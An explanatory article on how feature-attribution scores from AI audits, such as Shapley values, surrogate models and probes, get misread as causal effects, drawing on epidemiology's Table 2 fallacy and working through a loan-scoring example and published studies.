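# Why attribution scores from AI audits are misread as causal effects

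## What do audit scores report, and what makes a claim causal?

An AI audit is an examination of a system by someone, inside or outside the company that built it, who must judge whether the system is acceptable. Many audits produce a number for each input or internal feature of the system. A report on a lender's model may attribute one share of an applicant's risk score to income and another to a gap in employment. Readers tend to take each number as the amount by which that feature caused the decision. Whether that reading is justified depends on how the auditor computed the number and what the reader means by "caused". Epidemiologists call a similar error the Table 2 fallacy, which is to read every coefficient in one regression as the same kind of causal effect.

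### Three kinds of number

A feature attribution splits a single prediction into contributions, one for each input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as distributing credit or blame for the prediction. Each contribution is an attribution score, measured relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or population. Suppose a fertility clinic's model gives the average patient a 30% chance of a live birth and one particular patient 40%. The report might assign +15 percentage points to her embryo quality and −5 to her age, which add up to the 10-point difference. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* presents a real model of this sort, explained with SHAP, the common software for Shapley values. These are attribution scores that average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added.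 The paper warns that a high score for embryo quality or age is no evidence that changing that feature would change the chance of a birth, since the data are observational and several predictors are correlated.

A surrogate model is a simple model that an auditor fits to imitate a complex one. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a surrogate to inputs close to a single case. Suppose an auditor makes many small changes to one résumé, records how a screening system scores each version, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. A coefficient of 0.3 on years of experience then means that, near that résumé, the formula's score rises by 0.3 for each extra year. This describes the screening system only to the extent that the formula imitates it accurately.

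A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains to read a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used probes on four large language models to distinguish lies from honest replies. The audit reports how well the probe separates the two.

### Who acts on the numbers

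Banks routinely audit their own models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, says banks should usually validate a model before first using it. It lists interpretability measures as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound, and poor results can lead the bank to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI.

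Outsiders trust a company's internal audits less than external ones, partly because companies rarely share the results, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). External audits may be done by specialist firms, standards bodies, researchers, civil society groups or government bodies. A law signed in July 2026 requires major developers of frontier AI in Illinois to undergo an independent audit every year, and California has since created a framework and a registry for auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to rely on audit findings. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) names three uses for attribution scores outside the laboratory: contesting an adverse decision, auditing for fairness and meeting disclosure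 requirements.

An overseer is anyone who acts on an audit's findings, such as a regulator, a risk officer or a safety team. The causal reading matters because overseers change things. An overseer who orders a lender to drop an input needs to know what the scores will be without it. An adviser who tells a rejected applicant to earn more is predicting what the lender's model will do next year.

### Interventions, confounders, mediators and colliders

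Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, define a cause as something that changes an outcome when it is perturbed. Their example is a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. The finding holds in large samples year after year, yet giving people bookshelves would not improve their gums. Wealthier and better educated people own more books and also see the dentist more often.

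In an intervention, the investigator sets a variable to a chosen value and watches what follows, instead of observing the variable as it occurs. The usual notation marks the difference with a "do": E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y if someone set X to x for everybody. A variable can predict an outcome well even if changing it would not affect the outcome. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that predicts blood clots in cancer patients from two variables, the site of the tumour and the blood level of a protein called D-dimer. The protein appears after the clotting system has switched on, so it is a marker of a clot and not a cause.

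A causal diagram records who thinks what causes what. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives a small one:

```
           Income
          ↙      ↘
      Diet        Exercise
          ↘      ↙
           Weight
```

Income is a confounder of diet and exercise, a common cause that makes the two correlated. People who exercise little may also eat badly, although neither habit causes the other. Confounding can even reverse a comparison. In the kidney-stone data that Glymour reproduces from a 1986 study, a newer, less invasive treatment cleared 82.6% of stones and open surgery cleared 78.0%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Doctors had given the newer treatment mostly to patients with small stones, which are easier to clear. Comparing the treatments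 among stones of similar size removes this distortion.

Diet is a mediator between income and weight because income affects diet, which in turn affects weight. Holding a mediator fixed hides the part of the effect that passes through it. For example, exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol, so comparing people with equal cholesterol understates the benefit of exercise.

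Weight is a collider, a common effect of diet and exercise. Holding it fixed can create an association between its causes where none existed. A sedentary person of ordinary weight probably eats carefully, so among people of equal weight, less exercise tends to go with better eating. Glymour's medical example is a study restricted to hospital patients. Gallbladder inflammation and severe diabetes each put people in hospital, so among inpatients the inflammation can seem to go with milder diabetes.

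Adjusting for a variable is therefore good practice if it is a confounder and a mistake if it is a collider, while for a mediator it depends on the question. The data alone do not show which of these a variable is, so the analyst has to assume a causal diagram. As Bashir and colleagues stress, the causal conclusion is only as credible as the assumptions in that diagram.

### A loan example

A lender computes a risk score from two inputs:

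f = 0.5E − I

E is 1 if the applicant has an employment gap and 0 otherwise, and I is yearly income in tens of thousands. A higher score means higher estimated risk. Income is 5 for applicants without a gap and 3 for applicants with one. The gap causes this difference, so the diagram has an arrow from the gap to income. It also has an arrow from income to the score and one directly from the gap to the score. Income is therefore a mediator. One applicant in five has a gap, so the average income is 4.6 and the average score is −4.5.

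| Applicant | E | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Gap, with income kept at 5 | 1 | 5 | −4.5 |
| Gap, with income falling to 3 | 1 | 3 | −2.5 |

Changing only the first input raises the score by 0.5, from −5 to −4.5. Letting the gap also affect income, as it usually does, raises the score by 2.5, from −5 to −2.5. The other 2 points come from the change in income. Nobody in this population resembles the applicant in the middle row, so an auditor who wants the 0.5 figure must either read the formula or give the model an invented case.

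### Four meanings of "what drove the decision"

Sarpong and Commey collected causal statements from published applied papers. Some authors wrote that a feature caused the prediction, some that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score, and some that one feature mattered more than another for the underlying phenomenon. Such statements can be about the model, the applicant's circumstances or the event the model is meant to predict, and the answer differs for each in the loan example.

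The direct effect on the score is the change in a model's output when one input changes and the others stay fixed. For the employment gap it is 0.5. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, justify calling this effect causal. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the relations among the corresponding facts in the world, so they use separate symbols for an applicant's true features and the values entered into the machine. An auditor who can query the model can therefore measure a direct effect without a theory of the labour market. Reading an attribution score is not the same as measuring that effect. In the hiring audit of *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), the signal for each decision comes from intervening on the inputs that stand in for protected characteristics. The raw size of the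 attributions failed to identify the decisions that had been changed.

The total effect of a circumstance on the score is how much the score changes when the circumstance changes in the world and the other inputs change as a result. For the gap, it is 2.5. An applicant who wonders how losing a job would affect their credit is asking about the total effect, whereas a regulator who asks whether the formula penalises gaps as such needs the direct effect, 0.5. If the lender deletes E and scores people by f = −I, the direct effect of a gap drops to zero, but its total effect is still 2 because people with gaps still earn less. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) makes the general point that an input can have no causal role in the prediction while the real-world circumstance behind it still affects the prediction through later variables.

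Another weakness of direct effects is that their size depends on which other variables the auditor chose to name, so two auditors can honestly report different values for the same system. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier of face photographs. If the only concept in the explanation is whether the person is young, the whole influence of youth on the prediction counts as direct. If grey hair and glasses are added, part of that influence becomes indirect, and if every visible physical feature is added, none of it remains direct. The total effect is the same in all three versions, but to estimate it the auditor must know, or assume, how the circumstances influence one another.

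The effect on the outcome is the change in the real event being predicted, here default on the loan, when a circumstance changes. The lender's formula does not contain this effect. Lost income might make borrowers miss payments, so that gaps raise the default rate. Or defaults might come almost entirely from debts that people ran up before the gap, and the gap itself might change nothing. The formula can be the same in both cases, with the same direct and total effects on the score. Loan examples can confuse readers on this point because the lender's model decides who gets a loan. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) observes that the model's relation between inputs and loan decisions is correct by definition, but that this does not show what makes borrowers default.

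An attribution score can differ from an input's real effect on the outcome even when the model predicts accurately. The same paper imagines a model of stroke risk that matches the true probabilities exactly, so that when it predicts a 15% risk for people of a given age, profession, exercise habit and body mass, their risk really is 15%. Changing one of those inputs in the model may still give the wrong answer about changing it in a person, because a person who exercises more will also lose weight, and because the model may have picked up a spurious correlation. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, show errors in both directions using small simulated systems whose true causal effects they know. In one system, a first variable affects the outcome only through a second. The first gets a low SHAP importance although changing it would have a large effect, because it adds little to the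 predictions of a model that already includes the second. In another system, the variable is a consequence of the outcome, as D-dimer is of a clot, and it gets a high SHAP importance although changing it would have no effect on the outcome.

Readers often take a probe's result as evidence of internal use, which means that a model's behaviour depends on a piece of information held in its activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, an auditor can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. But the activations could predict refusal because of a confounder, another concept encoded in an earlier layer that affects both. To show that the activations affect refusal, the auditor has to replace them and see whether refusals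 change. Even a clear change supports a claim only about the conditions tested, and does not establish that the auditor has found *the* mechanism of refusal.

Suppose a neural network receives only income from the lender's data. Everyone with an income of 3 has an employment gap and everyone with an income of 5 has none, so a probe on any layer that preserves the difference in income will detect gaps without error. But the network never receives the employment record, so it would give a person with an income of 3 the same score with or without a gap.

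## What is the Table 2 fallacy?

Papers in epidemiology usually describe their participants in Table 1 and give the results of a regression in Table 2. A regression fits a formula that predicts an outcome from several variables. Each variable's coefficient is the difference in the outcome that goes with one extra unit of that variable among people who are alike on all the others. A study of aspirin and stroke that adjusts for age and sex might list all three coefficients together, though the researchers included age and sex only to get a fair estimate for aspirin. The Table 2 fallacy is reading the age and sex coefficients as effects of the same kind as the aspirin coefficient.

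Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the error in *The Table 2 Fallacy*. One of their examples is a study of violence at work and the later use of psychotropic drugs. Its Table 2 also lists figures for gender, age, cohabitation, education and income, but the study's text does not mention that readers might need to interpret the figure for gender differently from the figure for violence.

### Stroke, HIV, smoking and age

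Their main illustration is a hypothetical study of whether infection with HIV raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. In their first diagram, age and smoking come before infection:

```
Age      →  Smoking, HIV, Stroke
Smoking  →  HIV, Stroke
HIV      →  Stroke
```

The researchers fit one regression:

log odds of stroke = β0 + β1 × HIV + β2 × Smoking + β3 × Age

The odds of a stroke are the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one. A coefficient of 0.7 on the log-odds scale means the odds roughly double. Westreich and Greenland assume that strokes are uncommon, because adding a predictor to the model can change the odds ratio for a common outcome even without confounding.

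Age and smoking confound the relationship between HIV and stroke, and the regression adjusts for both. It includes no variable that lies on the causal path from HIV to stroke. So the coefficient on HIV, β1, is the total effect of infection on the log odds of stroke for people of any given age and smoking level.

Smoking affects stroke risk both directly and by raising the chance of HIV infection. The regression compares people with the same HIV status, so the smoking coefficient β2 measures only the direct effect. Epidemiologists call this a "controlled" direct effect because HIV is held at a fixed value. The age coefficient β3 excludes any effect of age that runs through smoking or HIV.

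All three coefficients are causal effects if the diagram is right, but only the first is a total effect. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page from the makers of the causal diagram program DAGitty, points out that a direct effect can be weaker than the total effect, stronger, or opposite in sign. A reader therefore cannot assume that it is a slightly smaller version of the total. The page attributes part of the confusion to regression itself, which treats the exposure like every other predictor. The output does not show why the researcher included each variable.

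The direct effect of age also corresponds to an intervention that holds people's smoking and HIV status constant as they grow older. Westreich and Greenland note that this would be unethical for smokers, whom doctors should encourage to cut down, and impossible to guarantee for people without HIV.

### An unmeasured cause

The second diagram adds an unmeasured variable U, such as a stressful job, that affects both smoking and stroke. The researchers run the same regression as before.

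U does not bias the HIV estimate, because it is connected to HIV only through smoking. Among people with the same smoking level and age, those with and without HIV do not differ in U. But smokers more often have the stressful job, so the smoking coefficient, β2, mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of the job.

The age coefficient is also biased, because smoking is a collider, meaning that both age and U affect it. If older people are more likely to smoke, then a young smoker is more likely than an old smoker to have the stressful job, since age does less to explain the young smoker's habit. Comparing old and young smokers therefore tends to understate the effect of age, because more of the young smokers have the added risk from the job. The researchers cannot leave smoking out of the model, since they need to adjust for it to estimate the effect of HIV.

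An invented linear version shows how far apart the numbers can get. Treat every variable as a continuous scale, and let age, U and the noise terms be independent, with equal variance:

Smoking = Age + U + noise

HIV = Smoking + Age + noise

Stroke = HIV + Smoking + Age + U + noise

Every direct effect on stroke is 1. An analyst without data on U can only guess it from the other variables. Smoking minus age equals U plus noise, so the best guess is half of that difference, and HIV adds no further information. Putting (Smoking − Age)/2 in place of U gives the regression that the analyst will find:

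Stroke = HIV + 1.5 × Smoking + 0.5 × Age

| Variable | Total effect | Direct effect | Coefficient when U is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Age | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Age has the smallest coefficient but the largest total effect. The figures in the last column are what the regression converges to in an unlimited sample, so more data would not remove this mismatch.

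### Effects that vary

The regression so far assumes that HIV changes the log odds of stroke by the same amount for everyone. If the effect differs between groups, researchers add product terms such as HIV × Smoking and HIV × Age. The effect of HIV is then β1 + β4 × Smoking + β5 × Age, and β1 is the effect for people whose smoking and age variables both equal zero. Westreich and Greenland count age from 40, so β1 refers to 40-year-old non-smokers.

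Under the first diagram, β4 is the amount by which smoking an extra pack of cigarettes a day changes the effect of HIV, but under the second it may not be. β1 is still the effect of HIV among 40-year-old non-smokers, and β1 + β4 is still the effect among 40-year-olds who smoke a pack a day. But U might account for the whole difference between the two groups, and then quitting smoking would not change the effect of HIV. Statisticians would still call the product of HIV and smoking an "interaction term", even though the two would not interact causally.

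Westreich and Greenland also suspect that researchers choose worse models because they want one easily interpreted number per variable. Flexible curves and machine-learning methods can fit the data better, but any coefficients they produce have no simple interpretation.

### Three million births

Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, measured the problem in the records of 2,963,888 single births in California between 2007 and 2012. Their main exposure was preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, and their outcome was birth before 37 weeks. About 30% of women with preeclampsia gave birth early, compared with 6% of women without it.

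They first put preeclampsia, a previous preterm birth, alcohol abuse and education into one regression, with the mother's age, race, smoking and body mass index. Then they fitted a separate regression for the total effect of each secondary variable. The figures are risk ratios, so 2 means a doubled risk.

| Variable | Joint regression | What the joint figure is | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | 4.65 | Total effect | 4.65 |
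| Previous preterm birth | 3.56 | Direct effect | 3.91 |
| Alcohol abuse | 1.49 | Direct effect, confounded by drug abuse | 1.15 |
| Under 12 years of education | 1.12 | Total effect | 1.13 |

In their diagram, a previous preterm birth raises the risk of another partly by raising the risk of preeclampsia. The joint regression blocks that route by adjusting for preeclampsia, and removing preeclampsia from the model raises the estimate for previous preterm birth by 10%.

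For alcohol abuse, two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions. Removing preeclampsia from the model raises the risk ratio from 1.49 to 1.61. Adjusting for drug abuse, which often accompanies alcohol abuse and was not in the joint regression, then lowers it to 1.15. The apparent excess risk falls from 49% to 15% overall, a much larger change than the one caused by confusing direct and total effects. The team had left out drug abuse because, according to their diagram, estimating the effect of preeclampsia did not require adjusting for it.

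The estimate for education barely changes because the diagram has no arrow from education to preeclampsia. The records fit that assumption, since 23.9% of women had under 12 years of education in both the group with preeclampsia and the group without. The example also shows that a joint regression can contain more than one total effect. DAGitty's more cautious version of the rule is that there is usually at most one.

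The corrected figures also depend on the diagram. Bandoli and colleagues concede that earlier preeclampsia may have caused the earlier preterm birth and may share causes with preeclampsia in the current pregnancy, which would bias even the figure of 3.91. The hospital records also lacked the date of each diagnosis, and many women develop preeclampsia after 37 weeks, when a preterm birth is no longer possible. The gap between a direct and a total effect depends on how common the exposures are and how strong each route is, so the 10% and 23% changes are not typical of the error in other studies.

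Even modest gaps between direct and total effects cause practical problems. Researchers planning a trial use published estimates to predict the size of the effect. If they mistake a direct effect for a total one, the trial may fail to reproduce it. A meta-analysis that pools direct effects from some studies with total effects from others yields an average that is hard to interpret.

### Remedies and an objection

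Westreich and Greenland start from a causal diagram and offer three ways to present the results. The simplest is to report only the main exposure's effect and list the adjustment variables in a footnote. This leaves room in the table for several estimates of the same effect under different causal assumptions.

Researchers who want total effects for the other variables can fit a separate model for each, leaving out the variables that mediate its effect. In the stroke study, the model for HIV would include smoking and age, the model for smoking would include age but not HIV, and the model for age would include neither of the others. In the linear example above, a regression on age alone recovers the correct total effect of 4, but a regression on smoking and age gives 2.5 for smoking instead of 2 because U, which is unmeasured, still confounds it. Fitting many models also raises the chance of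 at least one false positive.

The remaining option is to keep all the coefficients in one table and label each by type. Westreich and Greenland raise an objection to their own advice, that other researchers sometimes need the direct effect. Suppose another team studies HIV and stroke without data on smoking and wants to know how much the missing data could distort its result. The team needs the direct effect of smoking, because smoking confounds the HIV estimate only through its effect on stroke that does not pass through HIV. Westreich and Greenland accept this, but reply that the text should then call the smoking and age coefficients direct effects, and that the model must include variables such as U, even though the HIV estimate does not require them. If nobody measured U, labelling the coefficient a direct effect does not make it a valid estimate of one.

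Some later guidance is stricter than the original argument. *Common pitfalls in critical care research* advises against showing results for adjustment variables at all in causal studies, and *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* says that researchers should not treat the coefficients of confounders as meaningful. In the original argument, the smoking and age coefficients are valid direct effects under the first stroke diagram.

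### How common the practice remains

*A scoping review of Table 2 fallacy in the oral health literature* (2021) examined 421 observational studies published in four dental journals between 2013 and 2018, and found the fallacy in 189 (45%). The review counted a paper if it put one model's estimates for the main exposure and the adjustment variables in the same table. This criterion measures how papers present their results, so some of the 189 may have interpreted them correctly.

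Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 risk-factor papers from 2020 and 2021 in the *Lancet*, *BMJ* and *JAMA* families of journals. They judged that 58 aimed to explain an outcome rather than just predict it. Only three of those 58 showed a diagram of the causal structure they assumed. Most of the others used a fixed list of variables or let a statistical procedure choose, and neither method separates confounders from mediators and colliders. The review did not count how many papers committed the fallacy, and one author did all the assessments.

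The same review shows how papers can imply causation despite journal rules. *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials, so authors write "risk factor", which can mean either a cause or just a predictor. One paper on multiple sclerosis found no statistically significant association between patients' treatment and severe COVID-19, and concluded that this supported the advice to continue treatment. That conclusion makes sense only if the estimate reflects the treatment's effect.

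There is less evidence on papers published since 2021, and it consists mainly of warnings. *Lost without a cause* calls the fallacy very common in health promotion research, and *What question are we trying to answer?* uses it as an example of poor control of confounding in veterinary studies.

### A defence of risk-factor studies

The best-known dispute concerns OpenSAFELY, a study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million National Health Service patients in England. The researchers put age, health behaviours and existing illnesses into one model. In that model, current smokers had a lower estimated risk of death than people who had never smoked.

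Within weeks of the first version, Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020) published an open letter, *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*. They objected that the researchers referred to confounding and to a "slight protective effect" of smoking, which are causal terms, without considering the causal structure behind any of their estimates. Westreich and colleagues expected the press and the public to read the results causally whatever the researchers intended. They suggested other explanations for the smoking result, including uncontrolled confounding, adjustment for a mediator and adjustment for a collider.

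The OpenSAFELY team replied that it had never set out to estimate causal effects, and dropped the phrase "risk factors". Its *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)* argues that description is a third aim of research, as important as prediction and causal explanation. With a new disease, doctors need to know quickly who is dying. The team says descriptive work helped reveal that blood clots are central to COVID-19, and that its own finding of higher risks among ethnic minorities is a priority for later causal studies.

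This is a good reason to publish death rates by group, but a weaker reason to adjust each rate for everything else. A doctor who wants to know whether smokers are dying more often can compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers directly. The adjusted figure compares smokers with non-smokers who have the same record of diabetes, heart disease and many other conditions, some of which smoking may have caused. The open letter had already questioned whether such a figure is useful by itself, even in a purely descriptive study. The change of wording also did not prevent causal readings. According to *Lost without a cause*, readers and sometimes the study's own authors interpreted individual variables causally, and policies based on those readings may have put vulnerable people at greater risk.

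Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, offer a more limited defence of exploratory regressions. They consider them worthwhile for local planning and for studying a new disease, a new exposure or a population that researchers have reason to think is different. They think another study confirming that obesity is associated with diabetes adds little. They recommend reporting a "model-conditional association" instead of an "independent risk factor". In one of their invented examples, insulin treatment is associated with a 67% higher prevalence of poor blood-sugar control among 1,200 patients with diabetes. Doctors tend to give insulin to patients whose disease is more severe or whose earlier treatment failed, so anyone who read that figure as an effect of insulin might withdraw it from the people who need it most.

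### Transparent algorithms

In *Table 2 Fallacy*, a 2020 talk for the Royal Statistical Society, the epidemiologist Peter Tennant applied the argument to algorithms that screen job applicants, approve loans and diagnose disease. One response to opaque algorithms is to fit a surrogate model, whose features and coefficients anyone can see. Tennant welcomed the transparency but denied that it makes an algorithm interpretable. To interpret a coefficient, people need to know how the variables came about, and that knowledge has to come from outside the data.

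Tennant began with reports that bald men were more likely to have severe COVID-19. Older men are more often bald and are also at greater risk from the disease. In a model without age, baldness partly stands in for age and gets a large coefficient, which shrinks if the analyst adds age. Baldness therefore has no single importance, because its coefficient depends on which other variables the model includes. Tennant concluded that nobody should rank the features of a prediction model by importance.

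His other main example was the OpenSAFELY model. It is a simple additive formula with every coefficient visible, so opacity cannot explain the odd result for smoking. He suggested collider bias. Diabetes can result from smoking or from unmeasured causes that also raise the risk of death, so adjusting for diabetes can make smoking look safer than it is.

The lender's formula from the loan example is completely transparent, and its first coefficient correctly gives the direct effect of an employment gap on the score. Tennant therefore went too far in saying that a prediction model's features have no real-world meaning and that such a model cannot be interpreted, however transparent it is. His argument holds for the gap's total effect on the score and its effect on default, which applicants and regulators often have in mind.

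Arnold and colleagues suggested that people might be less likely to draw mistaken causal conclusions from black-box algorithms than from ordinary regressions, because the algorithms don't attach a number to each variable. But attribution tools such as SHAP add those numbers.

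## Which causal question does a Shapley score answer?

The lender's formula gives an applicant with an employment gap a risk score of −2.5, which is 2.0 points above the average of −4.5. Shapley values split those 2.0 points between the gap and the applicant's income. The gap's share ranges from 0.4 to 2.0 depending on the version of Shapley used, because the versions fill in unknown inputs differently.

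### The formula and its value functions

Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. In an audit, the players are the model's n inputs, and the score of input j is

φ(j) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The value function v gives the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The square bracket is the change in that output when j joins the known inputs, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. The loan model has two inputs and so two orderings:

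φ(gap) = ½ [v(gap) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(gap, income) − v(income)]

v is the average score, −4.5, when neither input is known, and the applicant's own score, −2.5, when both are. The Shapley scores for gap and income therefore always add up to the difference, 2.0. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) lists three further properties. An input that never changes v scores zero, two inputs that always change v by the same amount get the same score, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the models' scores. Only Shapley's formula has all four properties. But that result takes v as given, so it can't be used to choose v.

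The marginal value function, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], keeps the applicant's known inputs x_S and draws the remaining inputs X_R from the whole population. If only the gap is known, income takes its population average of 4.6, so v(gap) = 0.5 − 4.6 = −4.1. If only income is known, the gap term averages 0.1 because one applicant in five has a gap, so v(income) = 0.1 − 3 = −2.9.

The conditional value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages the model's output over people who share the known inputs. The people with a gap are exactly those with an income of 3, so v(gap) and v(income) are both −2.5.

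The causal value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], gives the remaining inputs the values they would take if someone set the known circumstances in the world. Giving people a gap lowers their income to 3, so v(gap) = −2.5. Cutting their income to 3 does not change their employment history, so v(income) = −2.9.

Asymmetric Shapley values instead keep only the orderings in which a cause comes before its effects. Here, that means the gap comes before income.

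| Version | v(gap) | v(income) | Score for gap | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −4.1 | −2.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Conditional | −2.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Causal | −2.5 | −2.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Asymmetric, gap first | −2.5 | not needed | 2.0 | 0 |

Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only if the inputs are independent. Their names are also confusing. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the marginal version as the most common and calls it "interventional", which a reader could easily take to mean the causal version. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses "plain SHAP" for the conditional version, but notes that other papers use it for the marginal one. If an audit report labels its method only as "SHAP", the gap score could therefore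 be 0.4 or 1.0.

### Why nothing confounds a model's inputs

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional value function. Because that function is hard to compute, their software approximated it with the marginal one. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that these efforts were a mistake because the marginal function had been the right one from the start.

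Their argument depends on distinguishing an applicant's true features from the values entered into the model. A gap lowers an applicant's actual income, but typing a 1 in the form's box for gaps does not change the number in the box for income. An auditor who sets some inputs by hand therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] becomes E[f(x_S, X_R)], the marginal value function.

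Epidemiologists can't use this shortcut. In the stroke example, an unmeasured stressful job biased the coefficient for smoking because the job affected both smoking and strokes. A stressful job may also affect which applicants have gaps, but it can change the lender's score only through the two inputs, and the auditor controls both. As long as the auditor can set every input, no hidden variable can bias the comparison.

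Janzing and colleagues support the argument with a model that ignores one of its inputs. The two inputs are always equal, both 1 in half of cases and both 0 in the rest, and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the second input a score of ¼, because knowing its value reveals the value of the first. The marginal version gives it zero. The same thing happens if the lender deletes the gap from its formula and scores people by f = −I. The applicant's score is then 1.6 above average. The marginal version attributes all 1.6 to income, while the conditional version attributes 0.8 to income and 0.8 to the deleted gap.

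They also ran a numerical test on smartphone movement data. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of the 561 recorded features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared both kinds of score with a known answer. The marginal scores came closer. However, the known answer was each coefficient multiplied by the input's distance from its average, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The test shows that the two kinds of score differ, but the case for preferring the marginal ones still depends on the argument about inputs.

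Flaxman and colleagues object that the argument holds only if no feature causes any other. The objection is fair when a reader wants to know about applicants' circumstances, but it does not apply to the boxes on a form, the case Janzing and colleagues had in mind.

### Direct effects are not total effects

A gap has a direct effect of 0.5 on the score and a total effect of 2.5, so the distinction between direct and total effects that caused trouble in the stroke regression applies here too.

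The analogy with the Table 2 fallacy is only partial. In the stroke study, one table mixed a total effect for HIV with direct effects for smoking and age. Heskes and colleagues point out that marginal Shapley values can represent only direct effects, because setting one input never changes another. A list of these values therefore does not mix the two kinds of effect, but a reader may mistake the whole list for total effects.

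The causal version is designed to include indirect effects, and Heskes and colleagues show how to separate them from direct ones. When the gap comes first, it adds 0.4 directly and 1.6 through lower income. When income comes first, the gap still adds 0.4 directly but nothing through income, because income is already known. Averaging the two orderings gives a direct part of 0.4 and an indirect part of 0.8, for a total of 1.2.

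### Why no version gives 2.5

One reason is the baseline. The total effect compares the same applicant without a gap (−5) and with one (−2.5). Shapley values start from the population average, −4.5, which already includes the one applicant in five who has a gap, so they capture only four-fifths of each effect. Four-fifths of 2.5 is the asymmetric score of 2.0, and four-fifths of 0.5 is the marginal score of 0.4. If nine applicants in ten had gaps, these scores would fall to 0.25 and 0.05, even with the same formula and labour market.

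Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, defend this kind of baseline. People prefer to explain events by unusual causes, so they blame a forest fire on lightning rather than oxygen, though the fire needed both. Lee and colleagues define a "natural total effect" that averages over the values a cause would ordinarily take, and for the loan applicant it equals 2.0. This is a reasonable measure of what sets the applicant apart from other people, but it poorly predicts what will happen to someone who is about to lose a job.

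The other reason is that Shapley scores average over orderings. The causal score of 1.2 is the average of 2.0, the gap's contribution when it comes first, and 0.4, its contribution once income is known. Fixing income first blocks the route through income, much as adjusting for preeclampsia blocked part of the effect of an earlier preterm birth. So in the loan example, the score does not isolate the total effect, even after allowing for the baseline. Heskes and colleagues nevertheless describe their scores as explaining the total effect. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), which uses a value function of the same kind, says the resulting score "strictly isolates the total causal effect" of an intervention on a feature.

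There is still a good reason to average. If rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, removing either one leaves the grass wet, so the total effect of each variable on its own is zero. Lee and colleagues use this example to argue that an explanation must consider interventions on several variables at once. But when one input causes another, averaging hides part of the upstream input's effect.

An auditor can remove the baseline by computing the gap's score for an applicant without a gap and subtracting it.

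| Version | Applicant with a gap | Applicant without a gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 1.0 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Causal | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric, gap first | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The marginal version gives the direct effect, and the asymmetric version gives the total effect. The causal version gives the average of those two effects, and the conditional version gives half of the total effect. These relationships are exact because the lender's formula is a simple sum. In a model whose inputs interact, the effect of a gap could differ from one applicant to the next.

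### The case for each version

Supporters of marginal values want scores that are faithful to the model. A regulator who asks whether a lender's formula penalises employment gaps is asking about the formula, and the lender cannot deflect the answer by disputing a diagram of the labour market. Marginal values also take less computation, since the software only has to mix the applicant's inputs with those of other people.

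Some of those mixtures match no real applicant. For example, to compute v(gap), the software combines a gap with an income of 5. This is harmless in a linear formula, but a complex model may behave erratically on combinations absent from its training data. The score then reflects behaviour that no applicant will encounter.

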